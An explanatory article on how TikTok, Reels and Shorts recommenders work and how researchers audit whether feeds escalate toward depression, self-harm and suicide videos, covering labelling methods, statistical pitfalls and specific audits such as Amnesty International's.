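# "Rabbit hole" effects in short-video feeds: how audits measure escalation toward self-harm, depression and suicide content

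## How short-video feeds learn, and what a rabbit hole is

TikTok, Instagram Reels and YouTube Shorts all show one short video at a time, filling the screen, and when the viewer swipes it away, another takes its place. A recommender system, rather than the viewer, chooses the next video. This software predicts which videos a person will watch and ranks them accordingly. The resulting endless stream is the feed, which TikTok calls "For You". TikTok alone has more than a billion monthly users, many of them teenagers.

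Parents, regulators and researchers worry that a short-video feed can draw a sad or anxious viewer down a "rabbit hole", in which a few videos about sadness or mental health lead to many more, and then to videos about depression, self-harm and suicide. Amnesty International's *Driven into the Darkness* (2023) argued that TikTok's feed does this, and cited the death of Molly Russell, a British fourteen-year-old who had viewed depressive content on Instagram. Several groups outside the companies have tried to test whether this happens, mostly by running their own accounts and recording which videos the feed shows them. Their results are easier to interpret if the reader knows how a feed picks videos and which meaning of "rabbit hole" is intended, since people use the phrase for at least three different things.

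### From upload to screen

A platform holds too many videos to score every one for every viewer in the time a swipe takes, so a fast, rough step first picks candidates. On Instagram, according to Meta's *Instagram Reels Chaining AI system*, these include reels from accounts the viewer follows and reels similar to ones the viewer has recently engaged with, and a lightweight model narrows the candidates to about 100. TikTok says in its introduction to its system that videos must pass moderation before they can become candidates, so any disturbing video in the feed has already passed that check.

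The system then estimates how the viewer will respond to each candidate. TikTok lists the chance that the viewer will like, share, skip or finish the video, or spend a certain amount of time on it. Meta's list includes the chance that the viewer gives up within three seconds. The system combines these estimates into one score. *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (2023), Arvind Narayanan's essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, describes the typical formula as a weighted sum, in which the system multiplies each predicted probability by a weight the company has chosen and adds the results. Suppose a company gives finishing a video a weight of 1 and liking it a weight of 2. A video with a 60% chance of being finished and a 2% chance of a like scores 0.64. One with a 30% chance of being finished and a 10% chance of a like scores 0.50, so it ranks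 lower even though the viewer is five times as likely to like it.

The system estimates how a viewer will respond to a video mostly from how similar viewers responded to similar videos. It judges similarity largely by behaviour, so viewers are alike if they engaged with the same videos, and videos are alike if the same viewers engaged with them. In TikTok's example, a stranger has engaged with two of the same videos as you, and the system may use the stranger's history to predict that you will engage with a third. Platforms also use captions, sounds and hashtags, but the method can work without them.

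The feed shows the highest-scoring videos first, with some adjustments. TikTok replaces videos that are too similar to those next to them, for example because they use the same sound, and applies other rules, such as not recommending videos by creators under 16.

Short video differs from older social media in how precisely it measures a viewer's response. Edelson, Haugen and McCoy, also writing for the Knight First Amendment Institute, point out that an app which shows one video at a time and waits for a swipe can measure how long the viewer stays with each video. A page of headlines gives a less exact measure. The app adds this measurement to the viewer's record and uses it in the next round of predictions. The model itself can also change quickly. *Monolith* (Liu and colleagues, 2022) describes a system that ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, built to keep training on customer feedback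 in real time.

Not every platform keeps these stages separate any more. *A Survey on Generative Recommendation* (2025) explains that Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company, has replaced them with a single model that generates the whole list of videos. The viewer's behaviour still influences which videos the model picks. In live tests on feeds with 400 million daily users, the model matched the older multi-stage system, according to the *OneRec Technical Report* (2025).

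### Why lingering counts as interest

Platforms infer what people want to see mostly from what they do, rather than by asking them, because behavior provides much more data. Narayanan calculates that someone who spends an hour a day on TikTok for four years, and skips half of what comes up, leaves a record of over half a million videos. Likes are rare by comparison. TikTok (2023) gives finishing a longer video as an example of a strong indicator of interest. Auditors disagree about how much each engagement signal weighs, but *When 'For You' Isn't For You* (Kaplan, Patel and colleagues, 2026) treats any amount of watch time as a signal.

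Watch time doesn't show why somebody watched. People stay with a video because it is funny, because it appals them, or because it describes exactly how they feel. Narayanan argues that this kind of feedback captures quick, automatic reactions and misses considered ones, so a viewer can dwell on an angry video, regret it later, and get more of the same. The same point applies to videos that provoke other emotions. "Luis", a 21-year-old student in Manila with bipolar disorder, told Amnesty International that a video which catches your attention comes back "even if you don't like it", and that you watch it again because it looks familiar. He thought about 80% of his feed related to mental health when he felt low. That is one person's estimate from memory, but the companies describe the same mechanism. Amnesty says that TikTok did not build its system to produce a rabbit hole of depressive content.

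Some people who are depressed linger on such videos intentionally, because they want to hear from others who are depressed and take comfort in it. The feed receives the same signal whether the lingering is intentional or a mistake.

Every system mixes in unfamiliar videos, because it would eventually learn nothing new by repeating what had worked before. A new TikTok user who names no interests starts with generally popular videos, and even long-standing users keep getting videos unrelated to their history. TikTok says it does this to counter the risk of an increasingly uniform feed. The mixing dilutes whatever topic has taken hold, but it can also bring a first sad video to someone who never asked for one. If she stops to watch, the system treats that as a sign of interest.

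Together, these steps form a feedback loop in which the viewer lingers on a topic, the feed serves more of it, and the viewer then has more to linger on. The loop can form around ordinary subjects too. Kaplan and colleagues ran test accounts (fake accounts that researchers operate to see what a feed serves) that searched for cooking videos, then went through 200 videos in the feed, watching those about cooking and skipping the rest. Cooking filled 44.5% of the feed, against 8.5% for an account that skipped everything. For sports betting, the figures were 44.5% and 1.5%. *Dynamics of Algorithmic Content Amplification on TikTok* (Baumann, Arora and colleagues, 2025) used accounts that rewatched and liked videos on one subject and followed the people who made them. The feed turned toward the subject after about 66 videos for gaming and 140 for food. Gaming ended up as 67% of the feed, and food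 as 52%.

Users can also reduce how much of a topic they see, though less reliably. When Kaplan and colleagues switched accounts from watching cooking videos to skipping them, cooking fell to 16% of the feed, about half the share in accounts that kept watching. Marking videos "Not Interested" reduced cooking to roughly its level in an account with no history. But when accounts that had been skipping a topic went back to watching it, the topic surged again in all five cooking runs and two of the five betting runs.

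### Three claims in one phrase

A "rabbit hole" in a feed can refer to three different effects. Concentration means that one topic takes up a growing share of the feed. Intensification means that the videos within the topic become more severe, such as moving from sadness to suicide. Amplification means that the feed serves more of the topic than the viewer's own behaviour warrants. People's stories describe the three happening together, but they can occur separately.

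Ana, an invented viewer, sees ten videos on Monday. Two are mild videos about sadness, and she would also have chosen two mild ones if she could have picked any ten on the platform. Here are three ways her Friday feed might look.

| | Sad videos in the feed | Severity | What Ana would choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 2 of 10 | mild | 2 of 10, mild |
| Friday, concentration only | 6 of 10 | mild | 6 of 10, mild |
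| Friday, intensification only | 2 of 10 | about suicide | 2 of 10, about suicide |
| Friday, amplification only | 2 of 10 | mild | none |

On the first of these Fridays, Ana has had a bad week and wants videos that match her mood, and the feed has changed accordingly. On the second, she has moved toward darker material and the feed has become darker too, but the topic takes up no more of it than before. On the third, Ana has cheered up, but the feed is the same as it was on Monday.

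Amplification may not be the only thing that matters. A feed that shows a suicidal teenager exactly what she would have looked for, as in the middle row, amplifies nothing but may still be dangerous.

Amnesty's glossary defines the rabbit hole effect as a narrowing of recommendations to one subject, on the assumption that the subject will stir strong emotions and keep the user engaged. This definition covers only concentration, so a feed could meet it without getting any darker, and a feed with two videos about suicide in every ten would not meet it. Amnesty's investigation also counted potentially harmful videos, so it measured more than concentration. *Modeling Rabbit-Holes on YouTube* (Le Merrer, Tredan and Yesilkanat, 2023) defines a rabbit hole as a quick departure from the mainstream videos that the site recommends to brand-new profiles. This definition doesn't consider severity either.

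Amplification is the hardest of the three to pin down, because nobody can see the last column of Ana's table. *What Will "Amplification" Mean in Court?* (Stray, Thorburn and Bengani, 2022) found people using the word to mean greater reach than under some other design, simply distribution, or showing people things they had not asked for. The first meaning requires a baseline. Twitter had a good one because it left 1% of users on the chronological timeline when it switched to an algorithmic one in 2016. Auditors of short-video feeds have to make their own, often with a control account, which is a test account that shows no interest in the topic. Baumann and colleagues used two baselines, the share of on-topic videos before the feed began to react and the share that accounts with a different interest received.

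*The Amplification Paradox in Recommender Systems* (Horta Ribeiro, Veselovsky and West, 2023) used a simulation to show that a recommender's measured effect can depend on how users choose from its recommendations. The simulation had 600 users and 600 items on five political topics, and it counted a topic as amplified if users consumed more of it than they would have picked from the full catalogue. Users who took recommendations at random drifted toward fringe topics. For those who began with one far-right item, the far-right share of what the system offered rose from about 13% to 17% in twenty steps. Users who followed their own tastes consumed less fringe material, on average, than they would have without a recommender. The results depended on how niche a topic was, not how extreme it was.

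The simulation gives a reason to be cautious about test accounts. An account that watches every sad video shows how the feed treats a person who does the same, but few people do. The reassuring part of the result applies less well to TikTok, because the simulated users chose from a menu of twenty items. Someone on TikTok has to see the start of a video before rejecting it, and a person in distress may not reject it.

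### What an audit is

Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, drawing on earlier work, define an audit as repeatedly and systematically giving an algorithm inputs and inferring from the outputs how it works inside. Outsiders use audits because they have few other ways to study feeds. Independent agencies can crash-test a car, but Edelson, Haugen and McCoy observe that nobody outside the major companies can collect meaningful data on what different feeds do to people. In 2023, Narayanan knew of only two published studies by major platforms on the effects of their own algorithms. Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues add in *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) that a regulator who orders a platform to change its feed needs some way to check that it did.

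In the cheapest kind of audit, a researcher opens a new account, scrolls by hand and records the screen. Other audits automate this with larger numbers of test accounts, which run alongside control accounts. Some researchers replay watch histories through test accounts to separate the algorithm's effect from the user's choices. More recently, teams have used a language model to choose what to watch, as a viewer would. Real users can also report what they saw, or make a data donation by handing over the viewing history that the platform holds on them. Companies can experiment on the system itself by keeping a holdout group of users on the old version to measure a change's effect, but outsiders learn the results only if someone publishes or discloses them.

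Audit methods that give researchers more control tend to be less realistic. Mosnar and colleagues note that a bot follows its script exactly, but no real person scrolls like that. Donated histories are the most natural evidence available, but researchers can't rerun them with one thing changed. Records of what a feed served can't show on their own how it affected the person watching.

### Why mental health is a hard case

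To audit mental health content, an auditor must judge how a video treats its topic, whereas for cooking it is enough to identify the topic. A therapist explaining how to get through a bad night, a teenager describing one, and a video that makes suicide look like relief may use many of the same words. The bigger problem is that these videos also share an audience, because feeds use viewing behaviour to judge which videos are similar. If people who watch videos about recovery also watch videos about despair, the system will rate the two as similar and predict that a viewer who lingers on one is likely to watch the other.

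*Seeking Help, Facing Harm* (Jamie, Ghasemian and Hosseinmardi, 2026) reports an audit of TikTok in which some test accounts began by searching for help and others by searching for expressions of distress. Among the accounts that then kept watching mental health videos, both groups ended up with about 45% of their feed on that topic. Those that had searched for help received more supportive videos, but they also kept receiving potentially harmful ones, including some about self-harm and suicide. The audit used four search phrases and lasted one week, so it can't show how TikTok treats help-seeking in general.

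The same audit shows how hard the sorting is. The researchers had a language model label the videos and checked 100 of its labels against a human's. They used the F1 score, which penalises both missed videos and false alarms and is 100 when there are none. The model scored 77 at recognising mental health videos, but only 65 at recognising potentially harmful ones and 64 at recognising supportive ones. Kaplan and colleagues got 95 for sports betting, on an easier sample.

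*Catching Dark Signals in Algorithms* (2025), an analysis of videos recommended to children and teenagers, found that most of the mentally distressing ones were not meant to distress anybody. Videos promoting mental health awareness could also distress young viewers by reinforcing a low mood they already had.

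## How auditors label videos and measure escalation

An auditor starts with a list of the videos in a feed, in the order they appeared, taken from a screen recording or from the data the app receives with each video. The auditor then labels the videos and uses the labels to calculate a figure, such as the share of the feed about depression.

Auditors must first decide whether to count views or unique videos. A video that the feed showed three times counts as three views but only one unique video. Large audits also often label only a sample. For *Auditing Exposure to Harmful Content on TikTok using Multimodal Language Models*, Saffari and Pierri (2026) collected 36,971 videos from test accounts in France, Italy and Sweden and ended up with usable labels for 5,227. Of the 3,862 videos in their first random draw, 294 were unavailable. If moderators had removed some of those for breaking the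 rules, the results would leave out some of the worst videos.

### Keyword lists

The easiest way to label videos is with a list of words and hashtags. A script marks a video as on topic if its caption contains any of them, and can process thousands of videos in seconds. Amnesty International used a list of 150 mental health terms for the main measure in its 2023 investigation.

Such a list misses relevant videos, such as one with no caption in which a teenager talks about wanting to die, and includes irrelevant ones, such as a comedian's video with a popular mental health hashtag added to reach more people. Creators also disguise words to get past moderators, so the list goes out of date. By the counts in Amnesty International's report, its list missed about half of the videos that its reviewers judged potentially harmful. Saffari and Pierri searched TikTok for 21 terms per country, on subjects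 such as gambling and drugs, and only 20% to 25% of the videos returned contained any of the terms in the caption or the speech.

Another problem arises when a script uses the same list of tags to decide which videos a test account rewatches. The account's behaviour steers the feed toward those tags, and the auditor then measures the effect by counting them. The count misses sad videos that carry other tags and includes cheerful videos that carry the listed ones. Amnesty International used this method and acknowledges it as a key limitation.

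### Human coders

People can judge tone, music and irony, but they are slow and they disagree. Auditors usually have two or three people label each video independently, then settle any differences by majority vote or discussion.

Saffari and Pierri had two native speakers per country judge whether videos were harmful under a scheme based on TikTok's rules. Across 300 videos, the coders agreed on 80.3%. This sounds better than it is. Two people who each marked a third of the videos at random would agree on about 56% of them, because both would say "harmful" one time in nine and both would say "harmless" four times in nine. Cohen's kappa removes the agreement that chance would produce:

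κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

The agreement score is 1 when coders always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than expected by chance. Here it was 0.54, which researchers conventionally call moderate.

When harmful videos are rare, kappa can be low even if coders agree on almost every video. Suppose two coders each mark three of the same 100 videos as harmful, but only one video is marked by both. They agree on 96 videos, but they would agree on about 94 by chance, so kappa is only 0.31. Reporting only the 96% agreement would hide that the coders disagreed on four of the five videos that either of them marked. But a low kappa on a mostly harmless feed doesn't prove that the coders were careless.

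The rule for settling disagreements between reviewers also affects the measured share of harmful videos. Suppose three reviewers look at 100 videos, all mark the same 20 as harmful, and split two to one in favour of marking another 10. A majority vote gives 30%, while requiring unanimity gives 20%. Amnesty International used majority votes in 2023, but its follow-up investigation, *Dragged into the Rabbit Hole* (2025), left a video out of the sad category whenever reviewers disagreed. Two accounts in the same study are comparable under either rule, but shares from different studies may not be.

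Voting can't fix a mistake that all the coders make. Saffari and Pierri's coders were graduate students applying TikTok's public rules, and a clinician or a depressed teenager might have labeled some videos differently. The young people Amnesty International interviewed differed in what they found upsetting, depending on their history and their mood that day. A "potentially harmful" label therefore means only that a video fits a written description.

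### Language models as coders

Auditors increasingly give the labelling to a language model that can read images as well as text. It is much cheaper: Saffari and Pierri spent about $50 on labelling their whole sample twice. They first tested four models against the labels their coders had settled on. The best was Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, which received eight still frames from each video along with the caption and a transcript. These are its results on 290 videos:

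| | Coders said harmful | Coders said harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Model said harmful | 52 | 24 |
| Model said harmless | 48 | 166 |

Precision is the share of the model's "harmful" labels that were right, 52 out of 76, or 68%. Recall, also known as sensitivity, is the share of the harmful videos that the model found, 52 out of 100, or 52%. The F1 score combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

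This comes to 59 out of 100. The model and the coders gave the same label to 75% of the videos (kappa = 0.42), but a model that labeled every video harmless would have matched the coders on 66%.

Models label videos less accurately when they have only text to work from. Gemini's kappa fell to 0.17 when it had only the caption and transcript. The F1 score of the classifier that Jamie and colleagues used to identify mental health videos fell from 77 to 36 when it had only captions and hashtags. *AI vs. Human Moderators* (2025) compared models with human reviewers on videos that advertisers might want to avoid. Gemini models found more of the relevant material, GPT-4o raised fewer false alarms, and human reviewers had the highest F1 score in every category.

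Some videos get no label because the model refuses to process them. Gemini refused about 1.1% of Saffari and Pierri's videos, and nudity was the most common reason where they could identify the type of video. When they counted every unlabelled video as harmful, and then every one as harmless, the rates changed by at most three percentage points. They ran no searches for suicide or self-harm, so their figures don't show how often a model would refuse those videos.

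A high score may also reflect an easy test. In *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok*, Pecher, Tuna and colleagues (2026) report that GPT-4.1 identified topics such as vaccination with 95% to 98% accuracy. They tested it on 350 videos they had chosen through TikTok's search, and they acknowledge that they may have skipped less clear-cut ones. Saffari and Pierri drew their test videos at random from those their accounts had collected. This test is harder and more useful, because a feed contains many borderline videos.

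### When harmful videos are rare

Even a classifier with good scores can greatly overstate the share of harmful videos in a feed when that share is small. Suppose 20 of 1,000 videos are harmful, or 2%. A classifier with a sensitivity of 90% catches 18 of them. If its specificity is 95%, it also wrongly flags 5% of the 980 harmless videos, which is 49. In total it flags 67 videos, or 6.7%, more than three times the true share. Nearly three-quarters of the flagged videos are false alarms.

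In a feed of 1,000 videos, 400 of them harmful, the same classifier catches 360 of the harmful videos and flags 30 of the 600 harmless ones. The measured share is 39%, close to the true 40%. If the first feed belongs to a control account and the second to an account that watches sad videos, the true ratio of their harmful shares is 20, but the auditor will measure 5.8. The difference between the two shares is more accurate, at 32 percentage points instead of 38, because the false alarms raise both shares and mostly cancel in the subtraction.

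The classifier's F1 score would also change, from 41 on the first feed to 91 on the second, with no change in how well it recognises either kind of video. If an auditor publishes only one F1 score for a mixed sample, readers learn little about how the classifier performs on the control accounts.

If a classifier makes mistakes at the same rate in both feeds, its errors tend to make a rabbit hole look weaker than it is. Jamie and colleagues use roughly this argument to defend their comparisons between accounts. But equal error rates are a questionable assumption for mental health content. An account that watches sad videos will also get therapists, breakup songs and people describing their recovery, and a classifier is more likely to mislabel these as harmful than videos of dogs. These errors would exaggerate the difference between the accounts.

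Platforms face the same problem on a larger scale. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest uses an LLM to estimate the share of views that go to rule-breaking content. If the true share is 0.1% and the model wrongly flags 0.1% of the acceptable content, about half of its detections are false. Pinterest therefore writes its instructions to the model mainly to reduce false alarms. Dobi and colleagues add that most false alarms are borderline material, close to what the rules forbid.

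An auditor who knows the error rates can work backwards with a formula known as the Rogan–Gladen correction:

true share = (measured share − false-alarm rate) ÷ (sensitivity − false-alarm rate)

In the example, (6.7 − 5) ÷ (90 − 5) recovers the 2%. A similar adjustment in *Using Fine-Tuned LLMs to Identify Indicators of Vulnerability* (2026), an analysis of British police logs, reduced the estimated share of incidents with signs of mental ill health from 29.4% to 22.9%.

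When the true share of harmful videos is small, the corrected share depends heavily on the false-alarm rate. If that rate is 6% instead of 5%, the corrected share drops from 2% to 0.8%. If it is 4%, the corrected share rises to 3.1%. An auditor who checks 100 harmless videos can estimate the false-alarm rate only to within about four percentage points either way.

The false-alarm rate can also change from one set of videos to another. Gemini wrongly flagged 24 of the 190 harmless videos in Saffari and Pierri's test, or 13%. But it flagged only 7% of the videos that their French accounts with a stated age of 19 saw before searching. The correction would give those feeds a negative share of harmful videos. Either this is chance, or the model raises fewer false alarms on those feeds than in the test. Saffari and Pierri say they couldn't establish whether the model was as accurate outside the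 test.

A model can get the total right on a test sample because its errors cancel out, then get it wrong on a sample with a different share of harmful content. In *Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026), a model called Zephyr estimated exactly the right share of hateful tweets in a set, 43.0%, even though it missed 31.6% of the hateful tweets and wrongly flagged 23.9% of the others. With the same error rates, it would have reported 28% on a set where 10% of the tweets were hateful.

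### From labels to measures

Suppose a session shows n videos, of which m are on topic, and s of those m are severe (for example, about suicide). Auditors use five main measures to test different claims.

| Measure | Calculation | Claim it bears on |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the feed | m ÷ n, for each session | Concentration |
| Severity within the topic | s ÷ m, for each session | Intensification |
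| Ratio to control accounts | m ÷ n for test accounts, divided by m ÷ n for control accounts | Amplification, compared with a viewer who shows no interest |
| Share recommended against share watched | m ÷ n in new recommendations, compared with the on-topic share of what the account watched | Amplification, compared with the viewer's own behaviour |
| Time to first exposure | Minutes or videos before the first potentially harmful one | None of the three on its own |

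An auditor needs several sessions to show concentration, and short sessions are noisy. If a feed steadily serves 20% sad videos, the share in a 40-video session can easily fall anywhere from 8% to 32%, and an auditor who reports the highest of ten sessions will almost certainly report a figure well above 20%.

Baumann and colleagues dealt with this by averaging the share over a moving window of videos around each point in the feed. They then used a statistical method to find where the feed began to change. To measure how steep the change was, they subtracted the share d videos before that point from the share d videos after it and divided by 2d. The share rose by about 0.9 percentage points per video for gaming and by 0.5 for food.

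It is easy to mistake concentration for intensification, because the share of the whole feed that is about suicide depends on both:

s ÷ n = (m ÷ n) × (s ÷ m)

Suppose 10% of an account's feed is about mental health at first, and a fifth of those videos, or 2% of the feed, are about suicide. A week later, half the feed is about mental health, and still a fifth of those videos are about suicide, which makes 10% of the feed. The account now sees five times as many videos about suicide, although the mental health videos it sees are no more likely to be about suicide than before. A cap on how much of one topic the feed can show would therefore help here, even if the platform couldn't recognise the severe videos.

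In their audit of polarising topics, Pecher and colleagues divided each account's viewing into half-hour blocks and separately measured how much of the feed was on topic and which side the on-topic videos took. They scored the second measure from −1, where all the videos take one side, to 1, where all take the other. For accounts that watched both sides of US politics equally, the score moved from about −0.7 to −0.8, so the feed leaned heavily toward one side from the start and drifted only slightly further. An auditor of mental health content could put sadness at one end of the scale and suicide at the other.

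Measuring severity this way requires finer labels than measuring concentration, and finer labels are less reliable. Saffari and Pierri's coders and model both labeled 52 videos as harmful, but they agreed on the main type of harm for only 15 of them. Reporting the share of videos at each severity level is safer than averaging severity scores, because an average assumes that the step from sadness to self-harm is as large as the step from self-harm to suicide.

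### Choosing a baseline

Dividing a topic's share of a test account's feed by its share of a control account's feed gives a ratio that is easy to understand, but the ratio depends heavily on the control share, which may be close to zero. In the tests by Kaplan and colleagues, cooking and sports betting reached the same share of the feed, but the ratio works out at about 5 for cooking and 30 for betting because betting videos were rarer in the control account's feed.

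With small samples, the ratio can vary widely or be undefined. If a control account sees one on-topic video out of 200 and a test account's feed is 40% on topic, the ratio is 80. One more on-topic video in the control feed would halve it. Saffari and Pierri compared the results of harmful searches with the feed before the search. In their first sample, two groups of Italian accounts had 15 to 17 videos from before the search, and none was harmful, so the ratio was undefined. After the researchers had labelled about 100 videos for each group, the harmful shares were 6.9% and 7.5%, and the ratios were about 7. Auditors avoid much of this problem by publishing both shares and the difference between them.

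A high ratio can also result from ordinary personalization, since any feed that learns viewers' interests will show more cooking videos to a cook than to a user with no viewing history. To claim that the feed went beyond what the viewer chose to watch, the auditor has to compare the videos the feed recommended with those the account watched.

Amnesty International did this in 2025 by plotting one share against the other. The two shares are equal along the diagonal, and a point above it means the feed returned more of the topic than it had received, as it did for sad videos. The researchers counted a video as watched if the account spent more than 1.75 times the video's length on it.

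Where the line for amplification falls depends on which videos the auditor uses as the baseline. Say an account gets 100 videos, watches the 10 sad ones twice and skips the other 90. Its next 100 recommendations include 25 sad ones. Measured against everything the feed showed, the sad share has risen from 10% to 25%, which looks like amplification. But all the videos the account stayed for were sad, so measured against those, 25% is only a quarter of the share its viewing suggested a user would want. Amnesty used the whole feed as its baseline. This is reasonable, since nobody picks everything they see, but a point above the line doesn't prove that the viewer got more sad videos than she would have chosen.

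### First exposure

"Within minutes" makes a striking headline, and it is weak evidence of escalation. Imagine a feed that ignores the viewer completely and in which 5% of videos, scattered at random, are harmful. The chance of seeing at least one in the first 40 is

1 − 0.95^40 ≈ 87%

Half of all sessions would reach one of these videos by the 14th video. A fast first exposure shows that such videos are common enough to run into, which matters especially if the account belongs to a 13-year-old, but it doesn't show that the feed moved toward them.

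A survival curve shows, for each position in the feed, the share of sessions that haven't yet reached a harmful video. In the random feed, it falls from 100% at the start to 60% by the tenth video and 13% by the fortieth. The curve uses the same information better than an average time to first exposure because it includes sessions that end without any harmful videos. The average has to leave those sessions out, so it underestimates how long exposure takes.

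To find escalation, an auditor can compare the curves for an account's first and later sessions, or for test and control accounts. If harmful videos are becoming more common, the later curve falls faster. Jamie and colleagues drew curves for TikTok in which nearly every session had reached a potentially harmful video by the fortieth video. Classifier errors distort this measure badly, because one false positive is enough to count a session as having reached a harmful video. A classifier with a specificity of 95% would flag at least one video in 87% of 40-video sessions even if the feed contained no harmful videos.

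Counting videos is better than counting minutes, because accounts scroll at different speeds. Saffari and Pierri's script paused for half a second to a second before scrolling, so it would reach the 14th video in about ten seconds. Jamie and colleagues' accounts spent about seven seconds or more on each video, so they would take over a minute and a half to reach the same video in the same feed.

### How much evidence a video provides

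Audits often report thousands of videos from a handful of accounts. These videos aren't independent evidence, because an account that happens to get a few sad videos early and watches them will get more later.

Treating repeated measurements of the same videos as independent can badly mislead an audit. In *Auditing Differential Visibility of Political Content on TikTok*, Ibrahim and Girmay (2026) tested whether TikTok hides one side of political disputes, using 556,946 hourly view counts for 2,753 videos from 67 creators. When they treated every hourly count as independent, the chance of so large a difference between the sides arising by luck came out below 1 in 10^140. The difference was no longer significant when they gave each creator one figure and compared the creators.

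Researchers who send several fake résumés to the same employer have a similar problem, and *Hiring Discrimination and the Task Content of Jobs* (2026) gives the standard adjustment. It relies on the intraclass correlation, which for a feed audit is the share of all the variation that lies between accounts rather than within them. It is 0 if the accounts are interchangeable and 1 if each account gets only one kind of video. The design effect is the number by which the auditor must divide the sample:

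design effect = 1 + (videos per account − 1) × intraclass correlation

If an audit has five accounts with 400 videos each, even a correlation of 0.05 between videos from the same account gives a design effect of 1 + 399 × 0.05, or about 21. The 2,000 videos then carry as much information as about 95 independent ones. If 20% of them are harmful, the margin of error is about plus or minus eight percentage points, compared with less than two if the videos are treated as independent.

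Scrolling for longer hardly helps, because with this correlation five accounts can never provide more information than 100 independent videos. Spreading the same 2,000 videos over 50 accounts would provide as much information as about 680 independent videos.

The correlation varies from one audit to another, so auditors should measure it. In *The Granularity Gap* (2026), an audit of chatbots that reused the same 350 prompts, the correlation between answers to the same prompt was 0.171, so 8,830 answers gave about as much information as 1,716 independent ones. Saffari and Pierri recalculated their margins of error for feeds and searches by resampling whole accounts as well as videos, and most hardly changed. But their accounts didn't choose what to watch, and the feeds of accounts that linger on sad videos have more opportunity to diverge. Amnesty International calculated its 2025 margins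 of error from 402 videos from two accounts at each point, treating the videos as independent. If the correlation between videos from the same account were 0.05, those 402 videos would give about as much information as 37 independent ones, and the margins should be more than three times as wide.

Ibrahim and Girmay used the simplest solution, which is to reduce each account to one number and then shuffle the test and control labels among the accounts. With three test accounts and three control accounts, there are 20 ways to divide the six into two groups of three. Even if every test account saw more harmful videos than every control account, two of the 20 divisions would separate the groups as cleanly, in one direction or the other. The result would therefore arise by chance 10% of the time, which misses the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. With five accounts in each group,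 there are 252 divisions, and the same separation would arise by chance less than 1% of the time.

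## Test accounts scrolled by hand

In the simplest audits, a researcher posing as a fictional teenager scrolls by hand, stopping on videos about the chosen topic and swiping past the rest. This requires no special software or permission from the company, but it takes hours, so these audits involve few accounts. Nobody can repeat one exactly, either.

Campaign groups have run the best-known audits using hand-scrolled test accounts. The Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Deadly by Design* (2022) tested TikTok. The group has since renamed itself the Center for Countering Digital Harm and published a successor, *The Looks Trap*, in November 2026. Amnesty International scrolled by hand in both of its TikTok investigations, alongside its automated tests. *Pervasive-by-design* (2025), by the Molly Rose Foundation, a British charity named after Molly Russell, covers Instagram Reels as well as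 TikTok.

| Audit | Accounts and stated age | What the researcher did | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Deadly by Design*, 2022 | 8 on TikTok, aged 13 (US, UK, Canada, Australia) | Watched relevant videos for 10 seconds and liked them | 30 minutes each |
| Amnesty International, 2023 | 3 on TikTok, aged 13 (Kenya, Philippines, US) | Rewatched mental health videos | Results for one hour |
| Amnesty International, 2025 | 3 on TikTok, aged 13 (France) | Watched sad and mental health videos twice | 3 to 4 hours each |
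| Molly Rose Foundation, 2025 | TikTok and Instagram, aged 15 (UK) | Viewed harmful posts for months, then watched what the feed served | 342 TikToks, 300 Reels |
| *The Looks Trap*, 2026 | 6 on TikTok, aged 13 (US, UK, Ireland) | Paused on and liked videos about fitness, looks and self-harm | 2 hours each |

None of these audits had a hand-scrolled control account, so each group had to compare its feeds with something else, such as the same feed an hour earlier.

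### Starting with no history

Amnesty International's French accounts come closest to showing what happens to a new user with a mild interest in sad videos. In July and August 2025, Amnesty ran two female accounts and one male account in hour-long sessions on different days. The researcher watched each video about sadness or mental health twice and skipped the rest.

Videos about sadness or disillusionment appeared in all three accounts' feeds within the first five minutes, before the researcher had signalled any preference. A French thirteen-year-old would not have had to look for them. These videos could be the start of a rabbit hole, but they aren't evidence of one, because the system had almost no activity to base its recommendations on yet.

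The feeds changed quickly once the researcher began rewatching videos. Within 15 to 20 minutes of the start, almost every video was about mental health, and up to half were sad or depressive. Two of the three accounts received videos expressing suicidal thoughts within 45 minutes, and the third received them within three hours. In the third or fourth hour, both female accounts received videos that stated or alluded to specific suicide methods. None of the videos appeared to come from mental health professionals or support organisations.

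The order of events suggests intensification as well as concentration. By the twentieth minute, mental health already filled nearly the whole feed, so its share had little room to grow. Amnesty reports that videos romanticising and normalising suicide still became more numerous over the following hours, so the videos within the topic must have become more severe. The rule was to rewatch anything about sadness or mental health, so the researcher didn't cause this by picking out the darkest videos. The evidence would be stronger if Amnesty had published the share of severe videos in each session, but it describes the trend only in words, and for only three accounts.

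The tests in 2023 used one account each in Kenya, the Philippines and the United States, again with a stated age of 13. According to Amnesty International, videos about mental health struggles filled more than half of the feed after 3 to 20 minutes, and within an hour the feeds included several videos that romanticised, normalised or encouraged suicide. The hand-scrolled feeds shifted toward this content faster than those of Amnesty's automated accounts. One likely reason is that a person identifies sad videos more reliably than a keyword list does, and so gives the system a more consistent signal.

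### What "within minutes" measures

*Deadly by Design* became known for reporting that TikTok recommended suicide content within 2.6 minutes and eating disorder content within 8 minutes, and that it showed teenagers videos about body image or mental health every 39 seconds. These numbers are correct, but each is easy to misread.

The figure of 2.6 minutes, or 2 minutes and 38 seconds, comes from the fastest of four accounts. Together, the four accounts saw six videos about self-harm or suicide in two hours of combined scrolling, an average of one every 20 minutes. If those six videos had appeared at random times across the two hours, with no escalation, there would be about a 42% chance that at least one account would see one in its first 2 minutes and 38 seconds. The fast first exposure could therefore easily have happened without escalation. It is still worrying in the feed of an account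 with a stated age of 13.

The 39-second figure depends on how the researchers scrolled. They spent ten seconds on each relevant video and swiped past the others immediately. If one video in five is relevant and dismissing each of the others takes two seconds, a researcher sees a relevant video every 18 seconds. A teenager who spends ten seconds on every video in the same feed sees one every 50 seconds. Measuring relevant videos as a share of the feed avoids this problem. The report has one useful comparison of shares, in which mental health videos in half of the accounts rose from 6% of the feed in the first ten minutes to 27% in the last ten.

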